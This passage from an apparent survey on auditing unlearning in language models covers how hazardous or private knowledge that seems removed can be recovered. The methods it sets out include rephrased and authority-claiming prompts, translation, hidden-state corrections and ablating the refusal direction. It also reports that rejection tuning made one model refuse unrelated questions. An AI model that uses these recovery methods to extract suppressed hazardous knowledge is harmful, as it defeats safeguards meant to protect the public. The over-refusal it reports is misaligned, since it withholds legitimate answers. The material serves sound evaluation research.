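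The cause of the remaining loss, 29% of the lost accuracy in biology and 55% in cybersecurity, is less clear. The note calls this part of the effect "deep" and suggests that RMU training rewrites the value vectors in its three layers, so neurons that used to contribute something useful on hazardous text now add noise. Removing the noise wouldn't restore their old contribution, so the stored information would be damaged. But the experimenters' attempts to check this were inconclusive, and removing two average directions may not remove all the noise.

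Targets other than a random one may also work. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a direction representing a concept to the hidden states of forget texts. To find the direction for truthfulness, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones and used its weights. Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, nearly as low as the 25.6% reached with a random direction. But the model also changed on questions unrelated to the forget set. Its score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by an average of 6.6 points, compared with 0.1 for the random direction. A direction from negative to positive sentiment cut the share of negative sentences that Zephyr labelled correctly from 82.5% to 43.9%.

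These side behaviours come mainly from choosing a meaningful direction, so they are only a weak objection to ordinary RMU. Dang and colleagues see them as both potentially useful and risky, since a developer could make an unlearned model more truthful or, with a different target, more biased. The WMDP scores matter more for an audit. They fell to near chance with either target, which fits the view that any large enough disturbance blocks access, whether or not it deletes the facts.

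### Editing the weights directly

Direct editing seems more likely to delete knowledge, because it starts by finding the parts of the model that matter for a concept. One approach is to weaken or remove the weights that appear most important for the forget set. Li and colleagues tried a method of this kind, selective synaptic dampening, as a comparison for RMU. On Zephyr it lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions only from 63.7% to 50.2%, while MMLU fell from 58.1% to 40.7%. Both halves of that result fit the earlier evidence that facts have backup paths and share their weights with other facts. (Attempts to find and ablate a concept at the level of single neurons or value vectors belong to the later discussion of looking inside the model.)

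The other approach is to redirect the concept. Rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), which Ye and colleagues propose, makes a model treat one concept as another, so that a question about Stephen King retrieves what the model knows about Donald Trump. It needs no training. The method first runs five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and averages the neuron activations at the last token of the name, in the MLP of one chosen layer. This gives $k_f$, a kind of signature for King. It then averages the hidden states at the same layer for each name, giving $h_f$ for King and $h_t$ for Trump. Finally, it changes the matrix $W$ that holds the layer's value vectors. The formula in the paper simplifies to

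$$\hat{W} = W + (h_t - h_f)\,\frac{k_f^{\top} P}{1 + k_f^{\top} P k_f}$$

The edit is called "rank-one" because the term added to $W$ is the product of two vectors. The fraction determines how strongly the edit responds to a given pattern of activations, and $h_t - h_f$ is the change it makes to the hidden state. When King's signature appears, the edit moves the hidden state from King towards Trump. Ye and colleagues use 100,000 Wikipedia entries to estimate which patterns the model uses for other text. The matrix $P$ filters out those patterns, so the edit should do nothing when they appear. Computing $P$ is slow but only has to be done once per model, and each redirection then takes seconds.

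This edit is designed to cut the link between a name and what the model knows about it. If a developer redirected varroa to the wax moth, another pest of beehives, the model would answer a question about varroa with advice on wax moths, but the edit isn't designed to find or remove the varroa schedule. The signature also comes from sentences that contain the name, so a question that describes the mite without naming it may never produce that signature, and the edit would then have no effect.

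Ye and colleagues had in mind people who send ordinary questions to a model on a company's servers, and within those limits the redirection works fairly well. In Llama 3 8B, it lowered the probability of the correct answer to simple questions by 71%, compared with 42% for gradient ascent and 47% for NPO. No test on people the model was meant to remember showed a fall of more than 8%. The redirection was less effective when the form of the question changed, with reductions of only 24% for multiple-choice questions and 29% for spelled-out answers. Ye and colleagues present ROCR as a way to stop a model from recognising a concept, which is a narrower claim than saying it removes the facts.

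Research on image generators draws a similar distinction. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it gradually, guided by a text prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) separates erasure that interferes with this guidance, steering generation away from a concept, from erasure that makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt. After the first kind, a model may still be able to draw the concept if something other than the usual prompt leads it there, much as a language model with a cut link may respond to a description. The second kind is closer to deletion, although the model could still produce such a picture. An appendix to the paper sketches a proof that adding fresh noise during generation gives some chance of producing an "erased" concept. But the proof assumes that the model keeps weak traces of the concept,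 particularly after guidance-based erasure. It therefore explains how such traces could resurface, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has any.

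## Testing through questions and answers

Asking questions is the easiest way to test whether a model has forgotten something, and if the model runs on a company's servers, it may be the only way an outsider can test it. But the same model can pass or fail depending on the wording and language of the questions and on how the auditor scores the answers.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose an auditor asks the hypothetical varroa model when to give the second treatment. The options are (A) when the bees swarm, (B) in midwinter, when the colony has no brood, (C) at the honey harvest and (D) in early spring. Auditors usually score such a question by letter choice, which means they put the question and all four options in the prompt and check which of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the next token. This takes one run per question and no grading of written answers. But besides having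 the fact, the model must compare it with the four options and output the letter of the best one, and unlearning can disrupt either step.

The auditor can instead leave the options out of the prompt and measure how probable the model finds the full text of each one as an answer:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\log p\left(a_{k,t} \mid q,\, a_{k,1}, \dots, a_{k,t-1}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token of option $k$, and $T_k$ is the number of tokens in that option. The option with the highest $s_k$ counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, so the formula divides by $T_k$ to avoid penalising long options. The auditor needs token probabilities for this, and not every company gives them to its customers.

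In the constructed case, the unlearned model might give each letter a probability of about 25% but score the midwinter text at −1.9 and the other three between −2.6 and −3.1. It would then choose letters at chance but still rank the right answer first. This could happen because four options full of beekeeping terms set off more of the noise that a method such as RMU trains into a model, or because unlearning damaged the model's ability to match facts to letters but left the facts intact. Real models behave this way too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of 23 publicly available unlearned models still ranked the right text first on most of the cybersecurity questions that the original model had answered correctly.

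A high rank alone doesn't prove that the model still has the knowledge, because the right answer is sometimes just the most natural sentence. The auditor should have a reference model rank the same texts for comparison.

Fill-in-the-blank questions ("The second treatment comes in ___") are harder to answer correctly by luck, though a strict scorer will mark "December" wrong if the expected word is "midwinter". Free-text answers are closest to what a user would see, but they are the hardest to grade. Some researchers count the words a reply shares with the right answer, which gives credit to wrong answers with similar wording. Others have a second model judge whether the two mean the same thing, but that model also makes mistakes.

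A reader can also answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Question writers tend to make the right option longer and more carefully qualified than the others. In the varroa question, only option B gives a reason. Suppose a model that knows nothing about the subject can answer 20 questions in a set of 100 this way. If it guesses on the other 80 and gets a quarter of them right, it scores 40%. An auditor who assumes that chance is 25% would mistake the extra 15 points for knowledge of the subject.

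To screen such questions out, the auditor can show several models only the answer options, shuffling the order each time. If the models keep choosing the right option, the auditor should drop the question. One correct choice isn't enough reason to drop it, since a model that guesses will be right about one time in four. The auditor should also balance the set until always choosing the longest option scores about 25%. Dropping every question whose longest option is correct would make the longest option always wrong, which a model could also exploit. The auditor should then run the reference model on the screened test, in case some shortcuts remain.

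### Changing the form of the question

Two papers from 2024 showed how much a benchmark score can depend on the exact questions. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues examined a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It did well on its developers' own measure, which rated how much familiarity with the books its completions showed, but on ordinary questions about Harry Potter it did about as well as the original model. In the position paper *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker and colleagues made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks. Some changes brought out supposedly forgotten information, and others revealed damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. The benchmarks were especially sensitive to changes that linked the two kinds of knowledge, such as asking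 about both in one prompt.

Ye and colleagues have since measured the effect of form more systematically. They use the term "form-dependent bias" for forgetting that works in the format used for unlearning but fails in others. The earlier figures for gradient ascent and NPO come from their benchmark, ORT (Out-of-Distribution Robustness Test), which covers 200 famous people and has four formats. The multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions test the same facts, as do the simple questions and those with spelled-out answers, so a difference within either pair must come from the form. ORT also has a parallel set of questions, in the same four formats, about knowledge the model should keep.

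The gap was widest for methods that teach a model to refuse. Rejection tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the target. The version of DPO in these experiments trains it to prefer that reply to the true answer. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the probability of the right answer.

| Method and model | Simple question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
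|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning, Llama 3 8B | 58 | 34 | 6 | 19 |
| DPO, Llama 3 8B | 49 | 27 | 4 | 12 |
| Rejection tuning, Mistral 7B | 33 | 24 | 11 | −3 (a rise) |
| DPO, Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 11 | 51 |

In Llama, rejection tuning more than halved the probability of the right answer to a simple question, the format it had trained on. On multiple choice, the probability fell only from 71.5% to 67.4%, so the model would presumably still choose the right letter most of the time. (The one large figure for spelled-out answers, DPO in Mistral, again probably reflects general damage, with a fall of 45% for retained facts.)

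Question format also affects how much collateral damage an auditor sees. Rejection tuning in Llama lowered the probability of right answers to simple questions about retained facts by 48%, and Ye and colleagues found that the model refused questions unrelated to the forgotten people. Its scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA hardly changed, because both are multiple-choice tests, but the damage showed on TriviaQA, which requires free-form answers. An auditor who checks for side effects only with multiple-choice questions could miss a model that refuses far too much.

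Multiple choice exposed the most remaining knowledge in ORT, whereas letter choice exposed the least in the cybersecurity models. This is probably because the methods trained on different things. A model trained to refuse plain questions may still answer multiple-choice ones. If a model has instead learned to produce noise on a whole subject, it will do so whenever enough of the subject's vocabulary appears. No single format is the strictest test for every method, so an audit should include the format least like the unlearning data.

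An auditor who asks many versions of each question also needs a rule for combining the results. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tries a diverse set of prompting methods and reports the accuracy of the best one. This suits a security audit, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Crediting the model with a fact whenever any version of the question gets the right answer would overstate what it knows. With four options and eight versions, a model that guessed independently each time would be right at least once on 90% of the questions ($1 - 0.75^8$). The reference model needs the same number of attempts as the model being tested.

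### Changing the language

Translation is another way to vary a question without changing the fact it tests. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each of the five language versions. They then trained each copy to forget two authors, using DPO with "I don't know" replies in one language at a time. Another model scored the answers by judging whether each answer and the true one implied each other.

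The table shows each copy's score out of 100 on the forgotten authors, in the language in which it had learned about them. It also shows how many points the copy lost or gained after unlearning in each language. The figures are averages over five choices of authors.

| Learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | German | Russian | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −13 | −16 | −7 |
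| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −10 | −8 | −3 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −90 | −3 | −6 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −16 | −95 | −17 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +6 | −77 |

Unlearning nearly always worked when it was done in the language of the original training, but its effect varied widely when it was done in another language. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish model's score by 55 points but did not lower the Chinese model's. Xiang and colleagues find that forgetting transfers best between languages that share a script and a family, such as English and German. They also report that it transfers more strongly from languages with more pretraining data. The table supports this for English but hardly for Chinese, since unlearning in Chinese affected the Turkish model less than unlearning in German did.

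The Turkish result seems odd because unlearning in English did so much damage, even though that model had scored only 11 beforehand when asked about the same authors in English. Xiang and colleagues propose that the model represents a question in much the same way whatever its language and has trouble only putting the answer into words. They tested this by asking the models questions in one language and telling them to answer in the language they had learned the facts in. For the model trained in English, this instruction raised the score on German questions by 61 points.

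A wrong answer in German means little if the model couldn't answer in German before unlearning either, so an auditor has to run the translated test on the original model too. Before concluding that a fact is gone, the auditor should also ask the question in one language and request the answer in another.

Xiang and colleagues also found a way to reverse much of the forgetting. They made a second copy of the English-trained model forget other authors and recorded the average difference this made to its hidden states at each layer. Then they subtracted that difference from the first unlearned model's hidden states in three consecutive layers while it answered questions about the authors it was supposed to have forgotten. This brought back about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. A random change of the same size had a much smaller effect. The correction came from questions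 about other people, so it can't have supplied the answers.

The unlearned model's hidden states also stayed close to the original ones through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late ones. Together with the recovery, this suggests that unlearning left much of the knowledge in place and blocked its output. However, the percentages are upper limits, because the experimenters tuned the strength of the correction on the same forgotten questions. The correction also requires access to the model's internals. The models had learned these facts shortly before unlearning, which may make them easier or harder to remove than facts from pretraining.

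### What Microsoft's 84.3% counts

The Microsoft Research post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026) reported that changed questions and strategic prompts could bring back facts a model had apparently forgotten. According to the news site eSecurity Planet, in *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), researchers recovered these facts "in up to 84.3% of tests".

The figure comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU's 200 invented authors and then made it forget two of them, who account for 40 questions. They used four methods: RMU and NPO, which have appeared already; SimNPO, a simplified NPO; and AltPO, which penalises the true answer while rewarding plausible alternatives.

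TOFU's forget quality score is based on a statistical comparison between the unlearned model and one never trained on the forgotten authors, and the best possible score is 1. NPO and AltPO each scored 0.919, SimNPO 0.999 and RMU 0.765. With only 40 questions, the comparison can easily miss a real difference. It also measures the probabilities of prepared right and wrong answers, not the answers the model writes when questioned.

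Gupta and colleagues then had a second language model rewrite the questions in eight styles and try again when an attempt failed. Some styles assigned the tested model a role, claimed special authority or imitated system-level instructions. Others posed a hypothetical, offered multiple choices, asked for structured reasoning, left a text to complete or simply requested a factual answer. A third model rated from 0 to 1 how much of the true answer each reply revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. The average success rate was 87.5% before unlearning. After unlearning, it was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU.

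The 84.3% is the result for the weakest of the four methods, and means that about 270 of 320 replies scored above 0.2. It isn't the share of forgotten facts that came back, because each fact appears in eight styles and a reply can pass by revealing only part of an answer. It also isn't a recovered share, because calculating one requires the score of a model without the knowledge. The paper compares the attacked models only with the model before unlearning, although it already uses a model that never saw the two authors to measure forget quality. Running the same attacks on that model would have shown how often a reply passes when there is nothing to reveal.

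The judge probably misgrades replies fairly often. One of the invented authors has a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother. The SimNPO model's reply called them an architect and a journalist, and the judge gave it 0.739. The RMU model's reply described the other author, a novelist, as a writer of programming books, and it still passed with 0.213. A correct reply padded with disclaimers failed with 0.190. A person checked ten replies by hand and disagreed with the judge on these three, but ten replies are too few to estimate an error rate. Gupta and colleagues also point to a strong correlation (0.924) between the judge's scores and a measure of shared wording. This is only mildly reassuring, because a wrong answer in the right style can score well on both.

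Some of the recoveries are still real. In the paper's showcase example, a model correctly says that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but this is weak evidence because anyone could guess it from his name. The AltPO model correctly named his literary prize, which is much harder to guess. An NPO model reproduced, nearly word for word, a sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. The study therefore shows that a model with high forget quality can still hold knowledge that a user can extract, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how much.

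Elaborate prompting may not have been the main reason for the gap either. Direct requests for a factual answer succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, while claims of authority and imitated system instructions averaged about 87%. Gupta and colleagues also asked the questions in seven other languages without special prompting, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) passed a threshold based on shared wording. Given the multilingual results, this low rate is weak evidence of forgetting. The facts were in English, and a model may never have been able to give them in Hindi or Japanese.

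### Refusal, confusion and absence

A correct answer that is too specific to guess shows that the knowledge remains in some usable form, as long as the prompt didn't supply it. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add enough new information to reteach the model what was meant to be removed. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may be refusing, it may be too confused to use knowledge it still has, or the knowledge may be gone.

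The auditor should count missing answers separately from wrong ones to detect refusal. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports two accuracy figures for multiple-choice biology questions, one over all the questions and the other apparently over only those the model answered. After RMU, Zephyr-7B got 9.7% of all the questions right and 38.6% of those it answered. The first figure is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so missing knowledge alone can't explain it.

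The same two figures help to explain what a changed prompt does. Translating the questions into Telugu tripled Zephyr's overall accuracy, to 29.8%, which sounds like a large recovery. But accuracy on answered questions fell to 31.2%, so the model was mostly just answering more often, with results not much better than guesses. A Llama model unlearned with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, behaved differently. When five worked examples from college chemistry preceded each question, its overall accuracy rose from 11.7% to 39.6%, and its accuracy on answered questions rose from 57.2% to 64.3%. That model evidently still knew a good deal of biology and had been failing to answer. (Accuracy on answered questions can flatter a model that answers only when it is fairly sure.)

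Auditors can also make refusal impossible by reading the probabilities directly in letter-choice or text-ranking tests, because one option always has the highest probability. If a model then scores well below chance on a large set of questions, say 5% with four options, it must be using some information about the right answers to avoid them.

Someone with the weights can go further and switch refusal off. An informal forum post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, reports trying this by removing the direction in the hidden states that carries refusal. The experiment worked cleanly on only one model, unlearned with a variant of RMU. Its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions did not recover, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Refusal therefore did not explain that model's low score, which leaves confusion or absent knowledge as explanations.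 Two of the other models, both unlearned with NPO or a variant of it, produced output too garbled to measure refusal.

The auditor needs control questions to tell whether a model lacks a fact or is confused. The auditor can give the varroa model a short passage that states the date of the second treatment and then ask for the date. A model that only lacked the fact would find it in the passage, while one that breaks down whenever the mite comes up would fail. The auditor should also ask about swarming and winter feeding in the same format, and reorder the answer options to check whether the model keeps choosing the same letter. Standard benchmarks can't replace these controls. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* that unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge without the benchmarks showing it.

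Missing knowledge is the most plausible explanation when the model doesn't refuse to answer, passes the controls, and does no better than the reference model in any format or language. Its mistakes should also be similar to the reference model's. The auditor also has to ask about the mite without naming it, because unlearning may have cut only the link between the name and what the model knows.

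## Testing specialised knowledge that depends on the concept

A model that can no longer identify varroa, a mite that infests honeybees, may still be able to describe how to treat a colony for it. An audit therefore has to cover dependent knowledge, meaning specialised facts that presuppose the removed concept, follow from it, or are normally reached through it. Whether such a fact should also have been removed depends on how it relates to what the developer removed.

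### Premises, consequences and neighbours

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical beekeeping model wants to remove only the fact that the second varroa treatment belongs in midwinter. Three other facts together imply it: the mites breed only in sealed brood, a midwinter colony has no sealed brood, and common treatments don't get through the wax caps. If the model keeps all three, anyone who asks for them can work out when to give the treatment. Successful unlearning has to remove just one fact from each set that implies the timing, and should leave the others alone.

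Other facts follow from the removed one. If the removed fact is the date when a beehive's winter treatment is due, for instance, it follows that a beekeeper should buy the treatment by November. A model that has lost the date should no longer be able to work out this deadline. If the model learned the deadline separately, it could in principle keep it, but the deadline reveals roughly when the treatment is due, so the developer has to remove it as well.

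The model learned a third group of facts alongside the treatment date, though they neither imply the date nor follow from it. For example, the same chapter of a manual may also explain winter feeding. Unlearning should leave these facts intact, but it often damages them. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, point out that a gradient-based method may suppress what a model knows about two researchers together just because their names often appear together in the training data.

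Research on model editing mostly tests consequences, by changing a fact and checking whether the model's other answers change to match. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* notes that unlearning has to work in the opposite direction, from the target back to the facts it can be inferred from. Consequences are still useful for testing unlearning. For example, *Breaking Chains* (2024) adapted MQuAKE, an editing benchmark, to ask multi-step questions after a model had unlearned single facts.

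*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* extends this to six kinds of reasoning. One question asks on which continent a man called Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France, the country that links him to the answer. Other questions involve an alias, ruling out alternatives, or reasoning backwards from something that did not happen. Results varied greatly with the kind of reasoning. One method, task vectors, trains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy by 59% on direct questions but by only 28% on questions that involve reasoning backwards.

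RMU showed the reverse pattern in the same model. Accuracy fell by 22% on direct questions and by 88% on questions that combine several conditions. The model evidently still had most of the facts but could not use them to answer more complicated questions. Failing a multi-step question is therefore weak evidence that a fact has been deleted, unless the model can still answer questions of the same form about facts it was meant to keep.

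### Deducing a forgotten fact

The following family is a constructed example. A model knows that Ada is Ben's parent, that Ben is Cleo's parent, and that Ada is Cleo's grandparent. The developer removes only the last of these, and the model stops answering direct questions about it. But the other two facts still fit the rule

$$(X, \text{parent}, Y) \wedge (Y, \text{parent}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{grandparent}, Z)$$

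With Ada for $X$, Ben for $Y$ and Cleo for $Z$, the rule lets the model recover the removed fact that Ada is Cleo's grandparent. To prevent this, the developer also has to remove one of the two parent facts. Removing "Ben is Cleo's parent" is enough, which makes two removed facts in total. Removing "Ada is Ben's parent" also works, but if the model has learned that Ben is Ada's child, the developer has to remove that statement too because it implies the first. The total is then three.

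Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define deep unlearning in these terms. A method deeply unlearns a fact if the given rules can't derive it from the facts the model retains. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal achieves this and from which nothing can be left out. The Ada example has two such sets, one with three facts and one with two. To measure how close a method comes, Wu and colleagues use

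$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

where $U$ is the set of facts the model has lost and $U^*$ runs through all the minimal sets. If the model has lost only the grandparent fact, it has lost one of three facts in the first set and one of two in the second, so its recall is 0.5. Anyone can still deduce the grandparent, though. A recall below 1 always means that some route remains open, however close to 1 it is. A second measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside the best-matching minimal set that the model still knows.

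Wu and colleagues invented their data because real knowledge bases have too many gaps. One might list country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. Their dataset, EDU-RELAT, has 100 fictitious people in four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. One of its 48 rules is that if Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross and Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, then Wyatt is Camila's child. They trained four language models on the data and made them forget one family fact at a time, for 55 facts in all. Forgetting one fact deeply could require removing more than ten facts. Finding every minimal set of facts to remove is too slow, so they used a random search, which found between 6 and 17 sets for more than half of the 55 facts. Missing a set could only make the reported recall too low.

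Every method has a setting that controls the trade-off between forgetting and damage. The table shows average recall when accuracy stays at 0.8 or above, and average accuracy when recall reaches at least 0.8.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, recall | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, recall | Llama 3 8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
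| Task vectors | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures. A fourth method, which Microsoft researchers had used to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter, did far worse, with accuracies of 0.07 and 0.19. Even 0.8 is a lenient standard, because a model with that accuracy has lost about 140 of its 700 facts to forget one, and with a recall of 0.8 the fact may still be deducible. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage, so the difficulty is in finding and removing the right premises. Most of the damage was to facts similar to the target. When gradient ascent reached a recall of at least 0.8, both Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones.

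### Inferring real facts

Rules about family relationships are exact, but most inferences about the world are only probable. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of guessing that a person is a chief executive from reports that they attend board meetings and sign the company's decisions. To account for such evidence, the researchers measured a model's confidence in each related fact and had another language model judge what could be inferred from those facts.

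The researchers started from YAGO3-10, a public collection of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia, and chose 200 target facts that Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5-7B knew. For each target, they searched the unlearned model for chains of up to three facts leading from the target's subject to its object. The model answered "yes", "no" or "unknown" to each candidate fact, and a fact counted only if the model answered "yes" with enough confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the facts found supported the target. The unlearning score is the average proportion by which this rating fell after unlearning, so 1 means the judge could no longer infer any of the targets.

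In most cases the score was at least 20% lower when the judge was given the related facts than when it was given only the target. With one version of NPO on Qwen, it was 0.389 for the target alone and 0.244 with the related facts. Some of the largest percentage gaps mean little, because several methods had hardly removed the target, and a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74%. The gap was smallest where unlearning had also damaged knowledge of nearby facts. One method on Llama scored 0.956 for the target alone and 0.904 with the related facts, but the model gave the same answer as before to only 17.5% of questions about nearby facts.

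One of the targets was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was uncertain about this, but it still produced the claims that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from those two claims. That inference is reasonable but not certain, so the result depends heavily on the judge. Wei and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. Where they disagreed, the students had often missed ways to infer the target from large collections of facts, and the judge had sometimes missed an inference with several steps.

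*Making LLMs Truly Forget* tries this approach on larger and newer models. It compares removing the target alone, removing every supporting fact that a search finds, and removing a minimum cut, which is the lowest-weight set of facts that breaks every supporting route found. The score measures how much unlearning weakened the supporting routes on average. With NPO and ordinary training on the retain set, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.387 for the target alone, with 93% of nearby answers unchanged; 0.999 for all supporting facts, with 20% unchanged; and 0.583 for the minimum cut, with 84% unchanged.

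Removing only the target can also accidentally damage its premises. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing only the target scored between 0.555 and 0.839 when training could change all the weights, and between −0.643 and 0.109 when it could change only a small set of added weights. An auditor therefore can't tell from the forget set which premises have survived, and has to test the model on them.

In the family study, Wu and colleagues use an algorithm to apply their deduction rules, and in the YAGO study, Wei and colleagues use a separate judge to do the deducing. Because the unlearned model doesn't make the deductions itself, the results show that a person with access to it could piece the target together, but not that the model would do so when asked.

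### Choosing the questions

An auditor must list premises and consequences before asking about them, and existing tests often rely on short lists. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles or the Harry Potter books. Its 100 test questions covered only about 0.8% of the facts the researchers extracted from the news and 7.1% of those from the books.

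A tool called LUCID turns the forget and retain sets into knowledge graphs, where each fact links two things, as in "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School". It deletes from the forget graph any fact that also appears in the retain graph, then uses a language model to write roughly four questions for each remaining fact. This produced 69,609 questions from 16,912 facts for the news, and 111,855 questions from 27,254 facts for the books.

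Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the new questions exposed up to a thousand times as many remembered answers as MUSE did, but there were also about 700 times as many questions about the news, so the change after unlearning is more informative. They tested a Llama 2 7B model trained on the news and counted an answer as remembered if it contained every word of the reference answer. After unlearning by gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the number of remembered answers fell by 45% on MUSE's questions, from 33 to 18. It fell by 21% on the new questions, from 4,688 to 3,702, so the method had looked about twice as effective on the smaller benchmark.

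Removing the overlapping questions mattered even more, eliminating 72% of the same unlearned model's 13,298 remembered answers. The model was supposed to keep those facts, so most of these answers were not failures to forget. The paper's figures show that overlap makes unlearning look less effective, although one passage says the opposite. In a manual check of the graphs, only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate, and the tool recognises an overlap only if both graphs state the fact identically. It also tests each fact separately, so it shows which premises remain but not whether the model can combine them.

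Rinberg and colleagues chose questions by their distance from the target instead. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found related Wikipedia articles, and had a language model write 352,961 questions about them. With all eight unlearning methods they tried on Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the new questions fell most near the target, but even on the closest ones it fell much less than on the WMDP questions themselves. They take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. The new questions may instead be easier because they were written from encyclopedia articles. Either way, a low WMDP score is weak evidence that a model has lost neighbouring knowledge.

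### Naming the concept or describing it

A more direct test of a cut link is to ask for the same fact with and without the concept's name. Peleg, Singh and colleagues did this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) for four topics, including the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They wrote three questions for each of 25 facts per topic. For one Challenger fact, the direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. The indirect question is how far into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. The reverse question is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them elicits it.

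The table shows the percentage of the Challenger facts that Llama 3.2 3B still revealed. In the first three columns, the unlearning data contained only direct questions. In the last three, it also contained reverse questions and a more varied retain set. Neither version included indirect questions.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
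| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Gradient Difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After RMU, the model gave one of the 25 facts when the question named Challenger, and at least 19 more when it didn't. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* also reports that "Challenger" with a capital letter always set off the disruption, even in unrelated questions, while "challenger" in lower case never did. RMU seems to have tied the disruption to the name in this model, whereas when RMU is used on hazardous biology, a description would probably trigger it too.

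The reverse scores are weaker evidence. There were only a few space shuttles, so a model could guess which one broke apart. Peleg and colleagues developed JensUn++, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun to give the answer, so the method's good scores show only that it controls the output well.

### A two-by-two test

An audit can vary both whether a question names the concept and whether it asks about the concept in general or about specialised knowledge that depends on it. The table shows one set of constructed questions for the beekeeping model.

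| | General | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Named | What does varroa feed on? | When should a beekeeper treat for varroa a second time? |
| Described | What does the flat, reddish-brown mite that clings to adult honeybees feed on? | When should a beekeeper treat a second time for the flat, reddish-brown mite that clings to adult honeybees? |

The two rows must ask about the same facts, so that only the name differs. The description mustn't reveal the answer or any of its premises. The one here leaves out that the mite breeds in sealed brood, because that is one of the three premises that lead to the answer, midwinter. As with translated questions, the auditor should first check that the original model can answer these questions.

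The next table gives constructed scores, as recovered shares in percent measured against a reference model.

| Named, general | Named, specialised | Described, general | Described, specialised | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 90 | 85 | The name no longer leads to any of the facts: a cut link, or a blocked output that the name triggers |
| 88 | 5 | 91 | 82 | The model recognises the name but no longer gets from it to the treatment: a narrower cut link or block |
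| 90 | 4 | 92 | 6 | The treatment facts are gone, or a block covers the whole topic of treatment |
| 5 | 80 | 8 | 84 | Only basic facts about the mite are missing, and the specialised knowledge is intact |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Deletion, a block on everything about the mite, or general confusion |

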